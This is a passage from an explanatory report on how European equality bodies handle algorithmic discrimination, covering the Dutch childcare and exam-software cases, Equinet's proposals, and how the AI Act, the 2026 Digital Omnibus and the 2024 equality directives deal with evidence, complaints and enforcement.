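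The government called the report clear but questioned whether it had taken enough account of the make-up of the population receiving allowances, according to a version of its reply held by 1848 (2022), an online archive of political documents. The Institute had partly accounted for this by comparing parents who used the same type of childcare, parents of the same sex and parents with similar numbers of children, and the gaps remained. But its data did not include income. Poorer parents receive higher allowances, so a rule that targets high allowances will select more people from any group with lower incomes. Legally, this did not prevent a presumption of discrimination, because the reason for a gap matters at the next stage, when the authority can try to justify it.

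### What happened to the individual complaints

The investigation let each parent start with a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the department then had to rebut, as the government acknowledged in a letter of 28 November 2022 on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications site. The complaints themselves still had to be decided. The department had to explain why it had selected a particular parent years earlier, or justify the practice behind the selection, whereas VU had been able to answer a presumption with records of one student's exams.

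Ilieva notes that most cases were still pending in February 2024, almost a year and a half after the report. The department said it received the complaints one at a time and had to answer each separately. Members of parliament referred to six judgments by autumn 2024 in questions published by Officiële bekendmakingen (2024). They wrote that the cabinet had accused the Institute of stretching the definition of indirect discrimination in the first five, and asked why the sixth had also found discrimination.

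The government's answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, show that the parents had succeeded only on indirect discrimination. The department still denied direct discrimination, and the Institute had agreed with it in every case so far. The risk model used nationality as an input, but the complaints had to be about race, and few parents could show that the model had selected them.

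The department no longer defended itself against claims of indirect discrimination when it could not justify the gap in a particular case, and accepted the finding instead. It did so in the case the Institute decided on 23 September 2024, which concerned the harsh approach to corrections and repayments. Even then, the parent could not get money from the Institute, which can neither impose fines nor award damages, as Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* points out.

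## What lessons did Equinet draw, and has the law followed them?

Equinet drew lessons about evidence, the burden of proof and enforcement, and EU law now includes most of what it asked for in some form. Much of this has yet to take effect. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. By the June 2026 deadline, 22 of the 27 member states had not reported full compliance with new standards for equality bodies.

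### Getting evidence about the software

The argument about evidence goes back to *Regulating for an Equal AI* (2020), a report that Equinet commissioned from two lawyers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, and published as their view rather than its own. In an introduction they signed with the chair of Equinet's board, they argued that opaque and complex systems make it harder for victims and enforcement bodies to check a decision, obtain evidence and get redress. They advised equality bodies to hire data scientists, open public inquiries and bring test cases. They also wanted governments to map where AI is used and to propose transparency rules, such as a register of the systems public authorities use.

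Robin Pocornie's complaint about exam software fits this argument well, because she could not inspect the program. The link is an inference, since the report appeared two years before she took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, gives equality bodies a way to obtain such evidence. It treats AI largely as a product safety issue. The provider, usually the company that developed a system, must assess and document it before selling it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and monitoring students during tests (Annex III). Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights see the documents if their government has named them for this purpose, as Ireland has done for nine bodies.

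Equinet's 2024 handbook on equality data had already shown caseworkers how to use outside research and statistics. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, turns to the companies' own records. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote the guide for Equinet, which released it in February 2025. These are the documents most likely to help in a discrimination case:

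| Document | Possible use in a case |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Shows what data the provider used and how accurate it expects the system to be |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Shows which groups the organisation using the system expected it to affect |
| Post-market monitoring data (Article 72) | Shows how the system has performed since its release |
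| Incident reports (Article 73) | Show whether the system has already caused serious harm |

Suppose a student like Pocornie complains in 2028. The equality body requests the technical documentation and finds that the face check fails in 5% of sessions with dark-skinned students and 2% of sessions with other students (both figures are invented). Pocornie had to rely on general research about face detection, but this student could base a presumption of discrimination on figures for the product itself. The university could still win, as Pocornie's did, by showing that this student had no more trouble than anyone else.

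If the documents do not compare skin tones, the equality body can ask for a test by sending a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must then organise the test and involve the equality body closely.

### What the documents may not settle

Mittelstadt lists unclear thresholds and the use of statistical evidence in legal cases among the open problems. In the invented figures, dark-skinned students are two and a half times as likely to fail the check, but the odds ratio is about 2.6. The Dutch Institute required an odds ratio above 3 in its childcare investigation, so this disparity would not meet that threshold.

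The Act does not resolve this, and it leaves providers to define a system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuses and expected accuracy. Mittelstadt considers this a serious loophole. A provider could declare low accuracy for a minority and later show that the system works as declared.

The loophole weakens enforcement of the Act more than it weakens a discrimination claim. Under equality law, a claim depends on the system's effects, so a declaration that the system works badly for a minority could even help the complainant. Article 82 of the Act also provides a partial remedy. After consulting the relevant rights body, the market surveillance authority must require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

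How much the documents contain will depend on harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. It is therefore too early to know whether providers will routinely report errors broken down by skin colour or ethnic origin.

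### The changes of 2026

These delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites slow preparations by national authorities. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028.

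Civil-society groups opposed the change. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights organisations, calls it a rollback of safeguards that do not yet apply. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a group that works on the law affecting civil society, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. The lack of standards was a problem, because equality bodies would have received documents of uneven quality. But these documents would still have given them more information than Pocornie had, and they must now wait another 16 months for them.

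The Omnibus also rewrote Article 77, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Equality bodies must now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which has to grant access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or the organisation using the system. The Irish equality body, IHREC, had warned its government in *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that this arrangement could cause delays and let the authority filter information. It wanted to keep the right to approach companies directly.

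How much equality bodies lost is debatable. The original article did not specify whom they had to ask, and Mittelstadt had already read it as requiring a request to the authority. They also gained, because the new wording of *Article 77* covers any information or documentation that the Act requires and no longer refers only to Annex III systems. The authority must act "without undue delay", but the article does not specify a number of days.

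Another change may help with a problem from the Dutch cases, where neither the university nor the tax authority held records of skin colour or ethnicity. The Omnibus lets more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary. Organisations that use an AI system can now do this, as well as those that develop one, but the Omnibus does not require them to.

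The Act also covers only software that infers how to produce its output, not software that merely carries out rules written by people. It would almost certainly not cover the Maltese insurer's database or the Dutch rule that selected large childcare allowances for checks, and it might not cover Svea's points system.

For such software, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) matters more. Article 8 requires member states to give equality bodies effective rights to the information and documents they need to establish whether discrimination occurred. The article applies to any technology, although states may assign the investigation to another authority. *Directive (EU) 2024/1500*, adopted with it, sets the same standards for sex equality in employment and self-employment.

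### Telling people about AI so that the burden can shift

*Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* sets out Equinet's July 2023 proposals for the final negotiations on the AI Act. Equinet wanted people affected by AI to have rights to information that would enable the burden of proof to shift, since someone who does not know about the software cannot put forward any facts about it.

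The final Act follows much of this proposal. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both rights depend on the high-risk category, so they may be of little use before December 2027.

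Neither article changes the burden of proof. Under the equality directives, the burden still shifts to the respondent only after the complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Showing that an organisation used AI is not enough, because employers, banks and universities use it on people of every origin.

An explanation can be enough in a case of direct discrimination. A proper explanation from Svea would have shown the Finnish applicant that his sex and native language had lowered his score, which was the core of the case he later won. Equinet does not connect its proposal with the Finnish decision, though that decision supports it better than any other publicised case. Even in that case, the Act may add little, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In 2019, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman had used data protection law to order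 Svea to explain its automated decisions.

Indirect discrimination is harder to prove, because an explanation of one decision does not show how other people fared. Leila, the telephone customer in the earlier example, might learn that the company asked her for a deposit because of her postcode and short payment history. Both reasons look neutral, so she would still need her survey of other customers. Pocornie knew from the first error message that software was causing her trouble, but that alone did not shift the burden of proof.

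The 2024 directives are more promising because they make the equality body responsible for much of this work. According to their recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, victims often do not have the evidence, and the new powers of investigation are expected to let equality bodies establish the facts for a presumption of discrimination themselves. An equality body can ask for data on all of a company's customers, while Leila can only ask the people she knows.

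### Complaints without a victim

In its 2021 position paper, *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, Equinet objected that the Commission's draft AI Act gave people no way to complain or obtain redress. The table compares Equinet's main requests on enforcement, from that paper and the 2023 proposals, with the Act as it now stands.

| Equinet's request | The AI Act after the 2026 changes |
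|---|---|
| Equality bodies can complain in their own name, without an identifiable victim | Any natural or legal person can complain about a breach of the Act |
| A complaint from an equality body triggers an investigation | The market surveillance authority takes complaints into account in its work |
| Authorities must involve equality bodies when they find a risk of discrimination | The authority must inform the relevant rights bodies and cooperate fully with them |
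| Equality bodies can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system | Only the market surveillance authority can require this |

If a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Mittelstadt considers this perhaps the strongest enforcement mechanism available to equality bodies, although they have to persuade the authority to use it. The mechanism can stop a harmful system but does not compensate people the system has already harmed.

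The 2024 directives require every member state to let its equality bodies submit observations to courts and to give them at least one of three further rights: to sue on behalf of victims, to join proceedings in support of victims, or to sue in their own name to defend the public interest. Only the last meets Equinet's call for cases without an identifiable victim, and governments are free to choose another. Even the minimum would give new rights to Malta's NCPE, which has had no standing in court.

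The directive bases the option of suing without a victim on *Feryn*, a 2008 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. A Belgian equality body had sued a company whose director said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The court accepted that discrimination can exist even if nobody comes forward as a victim. However, the director's statement was the evidence in that case, and a company is unlikely to say publicly that its algorithm is biased. The right to sue without a victim is therefore much more useful to an equality body that can also obtain the company's data.

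The directives also let governments decide whether equality bodies issue binding decisions or opinions, so other countries need not copy Finland's conditional fine. If a country chooses opinions, it must set up some form of follow-up, such as requiring respondents to report back. The directives do not change the scope of EU equality law, so its gaps in areas such as lending remain.

### Cooperation and money

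Equinet warned in 2023 that equality bodies and AI regulators could reach contradictory findings about the same system. The Act now requires them to cooperate closely and assist each other, and the directives require countries to set up suitable mechanisms for cooperation. The Finnish example shows what authorities can gain from cooperating, although Equinet does not use it in this way. One authority prohibited Svea's practice and another made the company explain its system, but the two complainants had to go to different institutions.

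Cooperating and reading technical documentation both take staff. The Council directive requires governments to give equality bodies the "human, technical and financial resources" they need for all their tasks, and its recitals mention the resources to assess automated systems. But the directive sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and leaves the amounts to national budgets. IHREC says the AI Act has given equality bodies more work and that their funding should reflect this. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, piloted a draft method for caseworkers in April 2026, which shows that they also need practical help.

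Member states had until 19 June 2026 to bring their laws into line with both directives. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists 22 that had not reported doing so in full. They include Finland, the Netherlands and Malta, where all the main cases arose. Only Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden are not on the list.

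At most five countries therefore met the deadline, and the Commission's list does not show whether their new laws are adequate. A country missing a single provision would also be on the list, so some of the other 22 may have adopted part of what was required. Malta's bill for a new human rights and equality commission had its first reading 11 days after the deadline. The Commission gave the 22 countries two months to respond. ENIL, a European disability organisation, explains in *The EU takes legal action against Member States* that the procedure can end in the EU Court of Justice with financial penalties, although most cases finish earlier.

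### How common is algorithmic discrimination?

Equinet's cases cannot be used to answer this question. Before a case appears in one of its publications, a victim has to suspect that something is wrong, know where to complain and do so. An equality body then has to take up the complaint, and someone has to choose it as an example. Many victims probably never complain. In an EU survey cited in the Council directive, 71% of respondents from ethnic or immigrant minorities knew of no organisation that supports victims of discrimination.

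Nobody knows what proportion of discrimination becomes public, so the number of public cases can't show whether the problem is rare or very common. Five public cases would imply about 500 instances if one in 100 becomes public, but about 50,000 if only one in 10,000 does.

The cases are also unusual because the people in them noticed a problem, and this affects Equinet's main argument about evidence. Sarah in Malta discovered that she was missing from her own policy, the Finnish applicant received a refusal and asked why, and Pocornie saw error messages. Hidden algorithms are the greatest problem for people who never notice anything, but those people could not become examples. The Dutch childcare investigation supports the argument best, because parents' files often did not show what had prompted a check, though even those parents knew that the tax authority was pursuing them.

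Better estimates would require investigators to choose systems without waiting for complaints. The Dutch Institute came close to this when it analysed data on every recipient of one benefit in two years, although complaints had prompted the investigation. In 2020, Allen and Masters suggested a broader version, in which one equality body might examine recruitment algorithms across Europe and another financial services.

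Routine statistics will probably help less. Under the Council directive, equality bodies must collect data on their work by protected ground and area of life. The European Commission (2026) adopted a common list of indicators for this purpose on 5 June. The directive does not require equality bodies to record whether software was involved, so a complaint about a credit algorithm could be counted in the same category as one about a bank employee.
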